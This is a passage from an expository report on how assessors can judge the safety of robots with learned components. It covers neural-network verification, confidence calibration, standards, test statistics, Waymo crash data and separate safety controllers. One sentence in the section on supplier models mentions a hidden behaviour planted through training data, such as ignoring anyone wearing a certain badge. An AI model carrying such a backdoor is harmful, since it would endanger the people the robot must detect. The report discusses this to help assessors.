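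A verifier, the software that searches for such a proof, typically starts with the range of allowed pixel values and calculates the range of possible results at each layer of the network. Suppose a positive final score means "person" and a negative one means "no person". If the verifier finds that the score must lie between 0.3 and 1.9, the property holds. If it can only narrow the score to between −0.2 and 2.1, the question is still open, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

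Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The leading tools in 2025 used the same general approach. A maker cannot expect the same success rate on its own network, because the participants vote on which problems go into the main track. Some problem setters had also removed the easy problems.

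In the competition, the tools had to prove or refute claims about networks that ranged in size from about a hundred parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 138 million.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | a safety condition holds everywhere in a bounded range of 2 to 6 state variables |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | ten rules about turn advice, based on 5 inputs |
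| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition for robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | same label if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | same label if chosen pixels change, from a single pixel to all of them |

The first two rows are the most useful for safety. When a component has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, engineers can state a rule about the machine's behaviour and ask for a proof over the whole range. The tools prove much less when the inputs are images. A bump that shifts the delivery robot's camera by a millimetre moves it a hundred times as far as in the indoor example. The vision transformers, a type of network common in current robot models, had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of their test images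 correctly. In another problem set, a much smaller network replaced most of an object detector.

The largest network in the competition is small by the standards of robotics. OpenVLA, an openly available robot model, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly fifty times as many. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) finds that many verification tools handle only fairly shallow networks of simple types, and that size is still a bottleneck in verifying modern robot models.

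Training a network to make proofs easier can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. One network labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could prove for 66.0% of the images that the network would keep the correct label under every change of up to two brightness steps. It ran out of time on another 6.6%. A network trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps labelled only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. A hospital would probably not accept a robot that overlooks more people in order to get better proofs.

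Local robustness also does not show that the answer is right. A network that labels a patient on a stretcher as a bed satisfies the formula if it gives the same wrong label to every slightly brighter or darker version of the picture. The proof covers only images close to x, and a new picture from the camera will probably be far from every x that anyone has checked. If a patient moves a little to the left, many pixel values change by much more than two steps.

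The tools can also be wrong. In the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample, NeuralSAT gave 94, and an unfinished new tool gave 955. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor could check important results with a second verifier. A proof about the file on the developer's computer may also not apply to the robot if the maker compresses the network to fit a cheaper chip.

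Formal verification needs white-box access because the verifier uses the weights in its calculations. But it requires little trust, since an assessor who has the weights and the written property can rerun the whole proof.

### Confidence estimates and unfamiliar inputs

A network normally attaches a confidence score to each answer. If the score is well calibrated, it matches how often the network is right. For example, about 90% of the images it labels "person" with 90% confidence should contain a person. Developers check this by grouping held-out images by score and counting the correct answers in each group.

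A separate detector can flag inputs that differ from the training data. One common method compares the network's internal values for a new image with those recorded during training. Another runs several networks on the same input and checks whether their outputs differ. To test the detector, the assessor feeds it unfamiliar scenes, such as smoke, balloons or a visitor in a carnival costume, and counts how many it flags. The assessor also feeds it ordinary corridor scenes to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

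These tests show how well the detector handles the kinds of unfamiliar input that somebody thought to test, but not whether it would detect others. Calibration is similarly limited because it describes average behaviour on images similar to the held-out set, so it can fail on unfamiliar scenes, where a reliable warning matters most. Some dangerous errors also occur on input that looks ordinary. A patient completely covered by a blanket may look much like the thousands of ordinary beds in the training data, so the network can be wrong with high confidence without triggering the detector.

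False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If the robot analyses ten images per second, a detector that wrongly flags one image in a thousand raises 36 false alarms per hour. The maker will want to turn the sensitivity down, or to require several flags in a row before raising an alarm, so the assessor should test the detector with the settings the maker will ship.

The rest of the robot also has to use the warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes this point about both calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. If the path planner receives only the label "no person" and never the low score behind it, the score protects nobody. The assessor therefore has to trace the warning from the network to the brakes. (Monitors that can stop the machine independently of the network are the subject of a later section.)

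An assessor can check calibration with black-box access if the network outputs its scores. Detectors that compare internal values require white-box access, and the assessor needs the training data to judge which inputs should count as familiar.

### Inspecting the network's inner workings

Researchers can also look for the parts of a network that produce a particular answer. For the camera network, an engineer might record its internal values for 1,000 images with people and 1,000 without, find a group of values that rises when a person is present, and switch that group off. If the network stops detecting people, the group helps produce that answer.

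Suppose the same group also reacts strongly to blue surgical clothing. The engineer has found a possible defeater, namely that the network may be detecting clothes instead of people. The assessor can then test the network with visitors in dark coats and with a row of empty scrubs on hooks. Inspection is probably most useful for directing tests to weaknesses that nobody would have guessed from outside.

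An engineer's explanation of how part of a network works is weak evidence that the network is safe. Finding one group of neurons that detects people does not rule out another group that overrides it in some situations. The explanation may also be true only of the images that the engineer studied.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper from September 2026, tries to close part of this gap by extending findings about a single input to a small neighbourhood around it. The paper also applies its method to the outputs of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. At one small distance, the method could guarantee the model's choice of next word for 40% of 50 samples. An earlier, narrower safety margin gave a figure of 54%, but some of those guarantees were false. The margin therefore seems to have been set partly by trial and error, which makes the guarantee weaker than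 a strict proof. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the language models in many current robots.

An inspection needs white-box access and, usually, a specialist. If the maker's researchers do it, the assessor should at least choose the images and repeat the decisive experiment.

### Sorting AI by technology and use

An assessor should demand much more of this evidence for a network that triggers the emergency stop than for one that chooses the robot's greeting. ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps make this distinction by classifying AI separately by its technology and by its use in relation to a safety function.

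The technology scale has three classes, depending on whether developers can follow the existing functional safety standards. For Class I, they can follow them fully. An example might be a simple model that estimates stopping distance from speed and load, because the physics is well understood and an engineer can check every term. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but developers can name additional methods that together give the necessary properties. For Class III, nobody can yet name a sufficient set of methods. The camera network is not Class I. Whether it is Class II or Class III depends on how far the assessor accepts the kinds of evidence described above, and experts could reasonably disagree.

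The other scale runs from A to D. The examples again come from the delivery robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | part of the safety function while the robot operates | a camera network that triggers the emergency stop |
| B | used only to develop the safety function | a tool that writes or tests the scanner's software |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | a path planner that often drives close to people, so that the scanner has to stop the robot more often |
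| D | outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | a voice module that greets visitors |

Levels A and B each have two subdivisions, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically. A network that only looks for signs of a faulty scanner would rank below one that stops the robot by itself.

TR 5469 then compares the risk of the different combinations, but only in qualitative terms, so the comparison cannot establish that a Class II network should be assigned SIL 2. For technology that cannot directly meet the existing standards, it divides development into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. Developers have to define acceptance criteria for each stage, which gives an assessor something to check, although the criteria are the developers' own.

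The usage scale is helpful for the path planner, which affects safety by determining how often the scanner has to stop the robot. If a new planner makes the scanner stop the robot a hundred times a day instead of twice, a broken scanner will injure someone much sooner. A maker might overlook this and argue that the planner has nothing to do with safety because the scanner will always stop the robot.

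ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. It is a technical report that informs developers and contains no requirements, so a maker cannot properly claim certification to it. Some confusion is still likely because the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as an Indian Standard in June 2024.

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. It will have three parts, Part 1 (*Requirements*), Part 2 (*Guidance*) and Part 3 (*Examples of application*). Part 1 was registered as a project in May 2024, and the latest recorded step for any part is the close of voting on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. According to the project description, the series will keep the original report's scope, give specific details on machine learning, and consider how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. For now,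 an assessor who uses TR 5469 should describe it as a guide to the assessment and name another document as the source of the requirements.

### Robots built on another company's model

All this evidence is harder to obtain if the robot's maker did not train the model. A small company rarely has the data or computers to train a large robot model from scratch, so it usually fine-tunes an existing one, training it a little further on recordings of its own robot. The existing model may in turn contain parts from elsewhere. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes how OpenVLA's vision system combines two earlier networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Meta and Google trained these on image collections that they have not released, so even a cooperative maker that fine-tunes OpenVLA cannot show an assessor all the data that shaped its robot.

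Researchers may have underestimated this problem. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies and then surveyed 128 practitioners. The practitioners broadly supported the list but pointed out that it omitted external components and dependencies on suppliers. The companies in the German project KIRR Real had reported similar difficulties documenting models they had not developed.

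An assessor's remaining options depend on whether the maker has a copy of the model or can only access it through the supplier's servers.

| Evidence | Maker has the weights but not the data | Model runs on the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training and data | only for the maker's fine-tuning | at most for the maker's fine-tuning |
| Held-out tests | possible with new images | possible, but only for the version running that day |
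| Variation tests | possible | possible, but only for the version running that day |
| Formal verification | not for a model of this size | impossible without the weights |
| Unfamiliar inputs | detectable only by comparison with the maker's own data | limited to the scores the server returns |
| Inner workings | possible | impossible without the supplier's help |

The assessor cannot rule out that the supplier trained the model on the images in a public test set. Recordings made at the hospital after the supplier finished the model avoid this problem. They do not help against a hidden behavior that somebody planted through the training data, such as ignoring anyone who wears a certain badge. A test would reveal that behavior only if someone wearing the badge happened to appear in it.

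A maker may reply that thousands of other robots already use the model without trouble. This is some evidence, especially if the supplier shares its incident reports. But those robots may have different cameras, speeds and surroundings, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that evidence for one configuration may not hold after a material change. The supplier could also let an assessor examine its files on its premises under a duty of confidentiality, and robot makers could then rely on the assessor's report. This seems the best solution where the supplier agrees to it, although a large supplier has little reason to do so for a customer who buys forty licences.

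In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) avoid the need to examine the large model by restricting what it can do. In their design, called FEARL, the large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, then sends a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a second network with only two layers of 32 units. This small network also receives readings from simple safety sensors, such as laser distances, and it alone chooses the action. The verifier looks for sensor readings at which the small network acts safely for every possible list of numbers from the large model.

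The guarantee therefore does not depend on how the supplier trained the large model, or on whether the model's interpretation of the scene is correct. In an indoor navigation task with SmolVLA, a ready-made robot model, the verifier certified 91.2% of the small network's input range in about 45 minutes. The certification is statistical, with a target of 99.99% confidence that the network breaks the rules in at most 0.5% of the certified range. For the remaining inputs, a filter replaces unsafe actions while the robot is running. The filter eliminated collisions in the simulated task, but the robot reached its goal in only 68.2% of attempts, compared with 80.1% without the filter.

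Corsi and colleagues also tried a variant on a real robot. The robot never collided in 18 runs with the filter, but it collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. Eighteen runs are too few to say much about rare collisions, but the difference in collision rate is large.

The proof takes the sensor readings as given, so it cannot show that the robot will avoid an obstacle its sensors miss. In the simulated indoor task, the robot measured distance along 11 laser beams across the 180 degrees in front of it. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 30 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so the pole of a drip stand could fit between them. The robot might then hit the pole even if the small network responded correctly to every reading. The design also cannot enforce rules that depend on understanding the scene, such as the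 paper's example that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table, because laser distances alone cannot express them.

For the delivery robot, an assessor could accept such a design as evidence that the robot keeps its distance from objects its scanner detects. A claim that the robot recognises a patient under a blanket would still depend on the supplier's model, and the assessor would need new tests for that claim. In either case, the certificate has to name the exact version of the model. If the supplier can replace the model on its servers without telling anyone, the assessor should limit the certificate to claims that hold whatever the model does.

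## What test results can show about rare failures

When Corsi and colleagues tested their safety filter on a real robot, the robot completed 18 runs without a collision. A robot that collides on 15% of its runs would still have roughly a 5% chance of doing the same, so the experiment cannot rule out a collision rate of about one in seven. An assessor can calculate this kind of limit for any test.

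### Tests without a failure

Suppose the delivery robot has the same unknown probability p of failing on every trial, and no trial influences another. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the assessor chooses a small probability a, usually 5%, and rules out every value of p that would have made a clean test less likely than a. The largest remaining value is the upper bound on the failure probability:

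> p ≤ 1 − a^(1/n)

For a = 0.05, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 20 successes in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The robot may be excellent, or it may fail one time in eight. For the same 20 trials, Gao and colleagues also give a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, which allows a failure rate of 16.8%. They use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. Both figures are correct, so a test report has to state whether its bound is from a one-sided or two-sided interval.

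The 95% describes the method. An assessor who always calculates the bound this way will get a true bound at least 95% of the time. The figure does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% probability of being better than the bound. That probability also depends on what the assessor believed about the robot before the test.

An assessor needs 59 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails on at most 5% of trials. A limit of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. If the robot fails once, the 1% limit takes 473 trials instead of 299.

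In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply such bounds to learned controllers that the assessor can access only as black boxes. They count a run as a failure if the controller misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. If they counted only safety violations, a controller that stopped attempting its task immediately could get a perfect safety score. Their procedure also keeps the acceptable failure probability separate from the confidence level. "95% reliable" is easy to confuse with "95% confident", and a buyer needs both numbers.

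The assessor also has to know about every attempt at the test. A robot that fails on 10% of trials has a 12% chance of passing a 20-trial test that allows no failures. If the maker can repeat the test five times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 48%.

### Comparing two systems

A hospital might want to know which of two robots is better, or whether an update has made its robot worse. Finding out takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose one robot has a true success rate of 60% and the other 70%. With 20 trials each, the worse robot will do at least as well as the better one about three times in ten.

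The usual standard for a comparison allows a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal systems, and requires an 80% chance of finding a real one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 below come from the normal distribution and represent these two requirements. The number of trials for each system is then:

> n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

A slightly different version of the formula gives the figure of 356 that Gao and colleagues report.

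Robotics researchers rarely run that many trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 learning-based methods for controlling robot hands. Only 39 of the papers reported the number of real trials per condition. The median was 15, and the most common number was ten. At 20 trials per condition, even a 20-percentage-point difference is not statistically distinguishable.

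An average over many tasks can be fairly precise while the results for each task remain imprecise. In the RoboLab tests by Yang and colleagues, the best model's overall success rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points if the attempts were independent. For a single task with ten attempts and a success rate near 50%, the margin is about 31 points. An assessor concerned about one situation, such as a patient on a stretcher, needs enough trials of that situation.

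Matched trials reduce the amount of testing needed. The tester gives both systems the same object in the same starting position and looks at the pairs in which only one system succeeds. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the outcomes differ in 30% of the pairs. At the same rate, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 233 pairs. The 30% is a guess, since the papers in the review do not report how often outcomes differ.

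Testers can also grade each attempt by how much of the task the robot completed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such grades with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial and stops as soon as there is enough. Abuelsamen reports that a test of this kind cut hardware trials by about 45%. However, an assessor must plan for early stopping, because the ordinary bounds are not valid if someone watches the results and stops at a favourable moment.

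### Dangerous failures per hour

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers usually state the failure rate per hour. If the rate λ is constant, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so an assessor needs about 3/λ hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ.

| Claimed limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | One robot running without pause | 500 robots running without pause |
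|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 2.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 25 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 8 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 7 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 680 years |

One dangerous failure in a million hours is also the upper limit for PL d, but that figure applies to control hardware and is calculated. The standard does not require anyone to run a robot for 340 years. The table only shows how much operation a maker would need if it had no other evidence.

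The eight-month estimate for 3 million hours assumes that all 500 robots run day and night. If they worked eight hours a day, it would take two years. A single dangerous failure would raise the required hours to about 4.7 million.

### The case against relying on tests

In 1993, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about flight-control software, where the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. They also argued that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that testing can confirm, and multiplying the probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often both programs fail together would take about as long as testing the complete system.

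Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year. If an assessor has no prior reason to prefer any failure rate and watches a system run for t hours without a failure, the standard Bayesian calculation gives a t/(t + s) chance that it will run for another s hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure. To be 99.9% confident that it will complete a single ten-hour shift without a failure, the assessor would need almost 10,000 failure-free hours.

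In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, with around 43 deaths expected over that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

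The argument applies to proving that a system is safe. Tests can reveal a dangerous system much faster. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a third-party assessment method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, 1,000 miles are enough for a 95% chance of at least one crash.

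### Four assumptions behind the numbers

The calculations above assume independent trials. Suppose a robot fails only in hospitals with a certain glossy floor, and the maker runs it 100 times in each of ten hospitals without a failure. Treating these runs as 1,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But the maker has sampled only ten floors, so the share of hospitals with the glossy floor could be as high as 26%. Another thousand runs in the same buildings would not lower that figure. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend analysing such results by site or task, and Abuelsamen makes a similar point about objects. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of different objects matters more than the number of attempts with each.

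An assessor who is unsure whether test runs are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat as unknown both the chance that a run fails and the chance that a run fails when the previous run failed. The assessor states how likely it is that failures cluster, and the final confidence takes this into account. That likelihood may be difficult to judge for a new kind of robot.

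Test conditions also have to match conditions in use. Suppose the delivery robot fails on 1 trip in 1,000 in strong glare and 1 in 100,000 otherwise (these figures are invented). If 1% of test trips have glare, the robot fails about twice in 100,000 trips. In a hospital with large south-facing windows, 20% of trips might have glare, and the robot would fail about 21 times in 100,000. The duct-cleaning robot from the hospital audit had the same problem with dust.

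GS and colleagues address this by adding different amounts of noise to a controller's sensor readings and movements. They calculate a separate bound for each combination, which produces a map of the conditions the controller can handle. The map is more informative than one average, but each combination needs its own trials. An assessor who calculates 95% bounds for 40 combinations should expect up to two of them to be wrong.

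The system must stay the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. An update can therefore return the count of test hours to zero. A maker who releases software every month would need about 4,100 robots running nonstop to collect 3 million hours on a single version.

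Finally, test results include only the failures that someone or something detects. If staff report only one in five collisions with a delivery robot, the upper bound on the collision rate after a year without reports is five times higher than if they reported every collision. Software that scores test videos can also miss failures. Gao and colleagues describe a model trained to judge task success whose balanced accuracy fell from 99% on its training data to 62% on new videos filmed from a person's viewpoint, where guessing would give 50%. No software can detect from video that the force inside a gripper exceeded its limit.

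### Using what the assessor already knows

An assessor usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as design reviews or results from an earlier model. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor can summarize this evidence as a single starting confidence, such as 90% confidence that a car causes at most one death per 10 billion miles, without assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. Many different sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

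After a test without deaths, the least favourable belief puts 90% on a rate of exactly one death per 10 billion miles. It puts the other 10% on a rate just above the limit the maker wants to claim. If ε is the lower rate, p the claimed limit and n the number of miles, the odds in the maker's favour become:

> final odds = starting odds × e^((p − ε)n)

To reach 95% confidence, the odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1. For a claimed limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that requires about 69 million miles of driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the same figure and compares it with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

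Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who begins at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost as many as without the method, while one who begins at 95% needs no test. The main question is therefore whether the starting figure is justified. A figure of 90% may be modest for a relay with decades of records. But for a learned camera network, an assessor has little evidence to support such confidence in a rate of one in 10 billion, and the maker's own confidence should not count as evidence.

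An assessor whose optimism turns out to be wrong also needs more driving data. In an example with 43 deaths, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* finds that the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. The least favourable version of the assessor's original belief is now that the car is so safe that deaths should almost never have happened. The recorded deaths contradict this, and it takes a great deal of further driving to make up for the contradiction.

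### Near misses

Near misses are more common than injuries, so an assessor can measure their rate sooner. If a hospital knew that one injury occurred for every 1,000 emergency stops close to a person, it could estimate the injury rate from a few weeks of stops. This method works for a different machine only if the ratio stays the same.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes figures that allow a rough check of this for minor and serious crashes. According to Waymo's safety data, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,024 crashes with a reported injury and 58 with a serious injury or death. That is one serious crash for every 18 with an injury. Waymo's cars had about 183 and 3, or one for every 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones. The prediction was too pessimistic in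 this case, but for another machine it could be too optimistic. (Three serious crashes are also too few to give a precise ratio.)

An assessor also learns little from near misses about hazards the robot never detects. A delivery robot that keeps at least 40 centimetres from everyone it recognises may record excellent distances and still drive into a patient it has classified as a bed. Near misses are more useful as warnings. If emergency stops double after an update, the maker should find out why, even if nobody can predict how many injuries the change will cause.

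### What driverless mileage can now settle

Since Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, driverless fleets have become large enough to provide direct evidence about some kinds of crash. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police data for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Does the mileage settle the comparison? |
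|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | yes |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | yes overall, but not in every city |
| Death | not reported separately | not reported separately | unknown | no |

The difference in serious crashes is too large to be plausibly due to chance. There were three, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. If the benchmark is accurate, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counted 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries, compared with a predicted 93.

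Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, because its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 on average over that distance, so they would have had a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths, one unchanged system and the national average death rate. If Waymo's cars caused 80% fewer deaths than that average, about 460 million miles would give a three-in-four chance of showing that they were safer. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles for the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that rate, the fleet could reach 460 million around the middle of 2027.

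Independent researchers have confirmed the general pattern. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS cleaned the federal crash reports itself and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

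IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because American companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This can show, for example, that collisions at junctions make up a smaller share of driverless crashes. But a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so the method cannot show whether its cars are safe.

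Waymo's result is also limited to city streets, without motorways or much snow, and the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Human drivers fail to report many crashes. Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark for this, using a national estimate that may not fit each city.

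The total combines every software version Waymo has used, though recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but the total is weaker evidence about the next version. Waymo relies on a safety case before each release and uses the crash data as a later check. Kalra and Paddock asked how to demonstrate safety before the public uses the cars, so data from a large fleet only partly answers their question.

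The maker of a hospital robot could provide similar evidence by publishing the robot's operating hours, incidents and software versions. It would also need a human benchmark, such as how often porters injure people with trolleys, and hospitals may not have those figures.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Running more simulations does not help if the simulator is wrong. Abuelsamen cites a robot controller that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones.

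Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct this error. They reproduce each real trial in the simulator, with the same object in the same position, and compare the two scores. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

> average simulated score on many extra scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) on the pairs

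Suppose the robot scores 62% on the real half of the pairs and 70% on the simulated half, so the correction is −8 points. If the robot scores 73% on the extra simulated scenes, its estimated real performance is 65%.

The uncertainty of the estimate has two parts. With n pairs and N extra simulations, its variance is:

> Var(real − simulated) / n + Var(simulated) / N

Running more simulations shrinks the variance from the simulated scores towards zero, but only more real trials can shrink the variance from the differences between paired real and simulated scores. With n real trials alone, the variance of the estimate is Var(real) / n. The simulator therefore reduces the number of real trials needed only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

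Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 pairs and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations.

| Controller and task | Correlation within pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, an object in one of four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
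| π0, an object in one of three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

In the last case, the robot succeeded more often, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. This is a problem for safety tests, because a robot that is nearly ready for certification should rarely fail. Even in the best case, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 without simulation. Running up to 50,000 extra simulations with π0 brought almost no further benefit after the first 5,000.

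Even if a maker shows that its simulator agrees very well with reality on average, the simulator may be poor at predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed, which the paired method requires. For example, Gao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 for one simulator, which they calculated from the average success rates of six versions of a controller. Such a simulator can help developers choose the best version.

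The bound from the beginning of this section also applies to the simulator. Even if real and simulated runs agree in all 60 pairs, the robot could still succeed in simulation but fail in reality in almost 5% of scenes. A million successful simulations cannot lower that figure unless the assessor has some other reason to trust the simulator.

Simulation is more useful when the assessor divides a rare accident into a rare situation and the robot's response to it. Suppose a child runs in front of the delivery robot on 1 trip in 100,000, and the robot hits the child in 1% of those cases. That is one collision in 10 million trips, and ordinary testing would need about 30 million trips to establish that rate. A tester can instead stage the situation repeatedly with a child-sized dummy. 299 runs without a collision would support the 1% figure, provided the dummy moves and looks enough like a child.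 In a simulator, the equivalent technique is importance sampling, which runs dangerous scenes far more often than they occur and then gives each result less weight.

Both calculations depend on the estimate that children run out on 1 trip in 100,000. If the true figure for a children's ward is 1 in 1,000, the robot will hit a child 100 times as often as calculated. The calculations also leave out any situation that nobody thought of.

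Search methods can find some of those situations. The software changes the simulated scene step by step until the robot fails, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure. Liu and colleagues found several previously unknown unsafe situations this way when testing Autoware.Universe. A simulated failure may come from a flaw in the simulator, so the assessor should try to reproduce it with the real machine. If the real robot also hits the dummy, the maker has a hazard to fix, even if the simulator is inaccurate in other respects.

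## Safety functions that do not depend on the learned component

A maker who cannot show that a network almost never fails can still limit the harm its failures cause. In many machines, the learned component outputs a proposed movement, and a separate safety controller with its own sensors slows or stops the machine if the movement would break a written rule. The controller is simple enough for an assessor to examine with engineering methods that predate machine learning.

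*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes two methods from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person as long as the contact transfers little enough energy. Engineers convert the energy limit into a top speed:

> v = F / √(μk)

F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the product of the two colliding masses divided by their sum. With the abdomen's pain threshold of 220 newtons, an assumed stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, and assumed moving masses of 15 kilograms for the arm and 40 kilograms for the torso, the arm may move at up to 0.67 metres per second. A heavier arm would have to move more slowly.

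In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before it touches anyone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two fields around an arm. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are empty. When someone enters the outer warning field, the permitted speed falls steadily as they approach, reaching half when they are halfway across. If they reach the inner field, the controller triggers a protective stop. Unlike an emergency stop, this does not require anyone to press a button.

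### Certifying the limit without judging the network

Suppose an arm in a hospital's supply room packs surgical trays, and a network chooses each movement from camera images. The maker wants a certificate for one safety function, which has to bring the arm to a standstill before anyone can touch it. An assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Assume the worst about the network. It may send any command at any moment, including full speed towards a worker's face.
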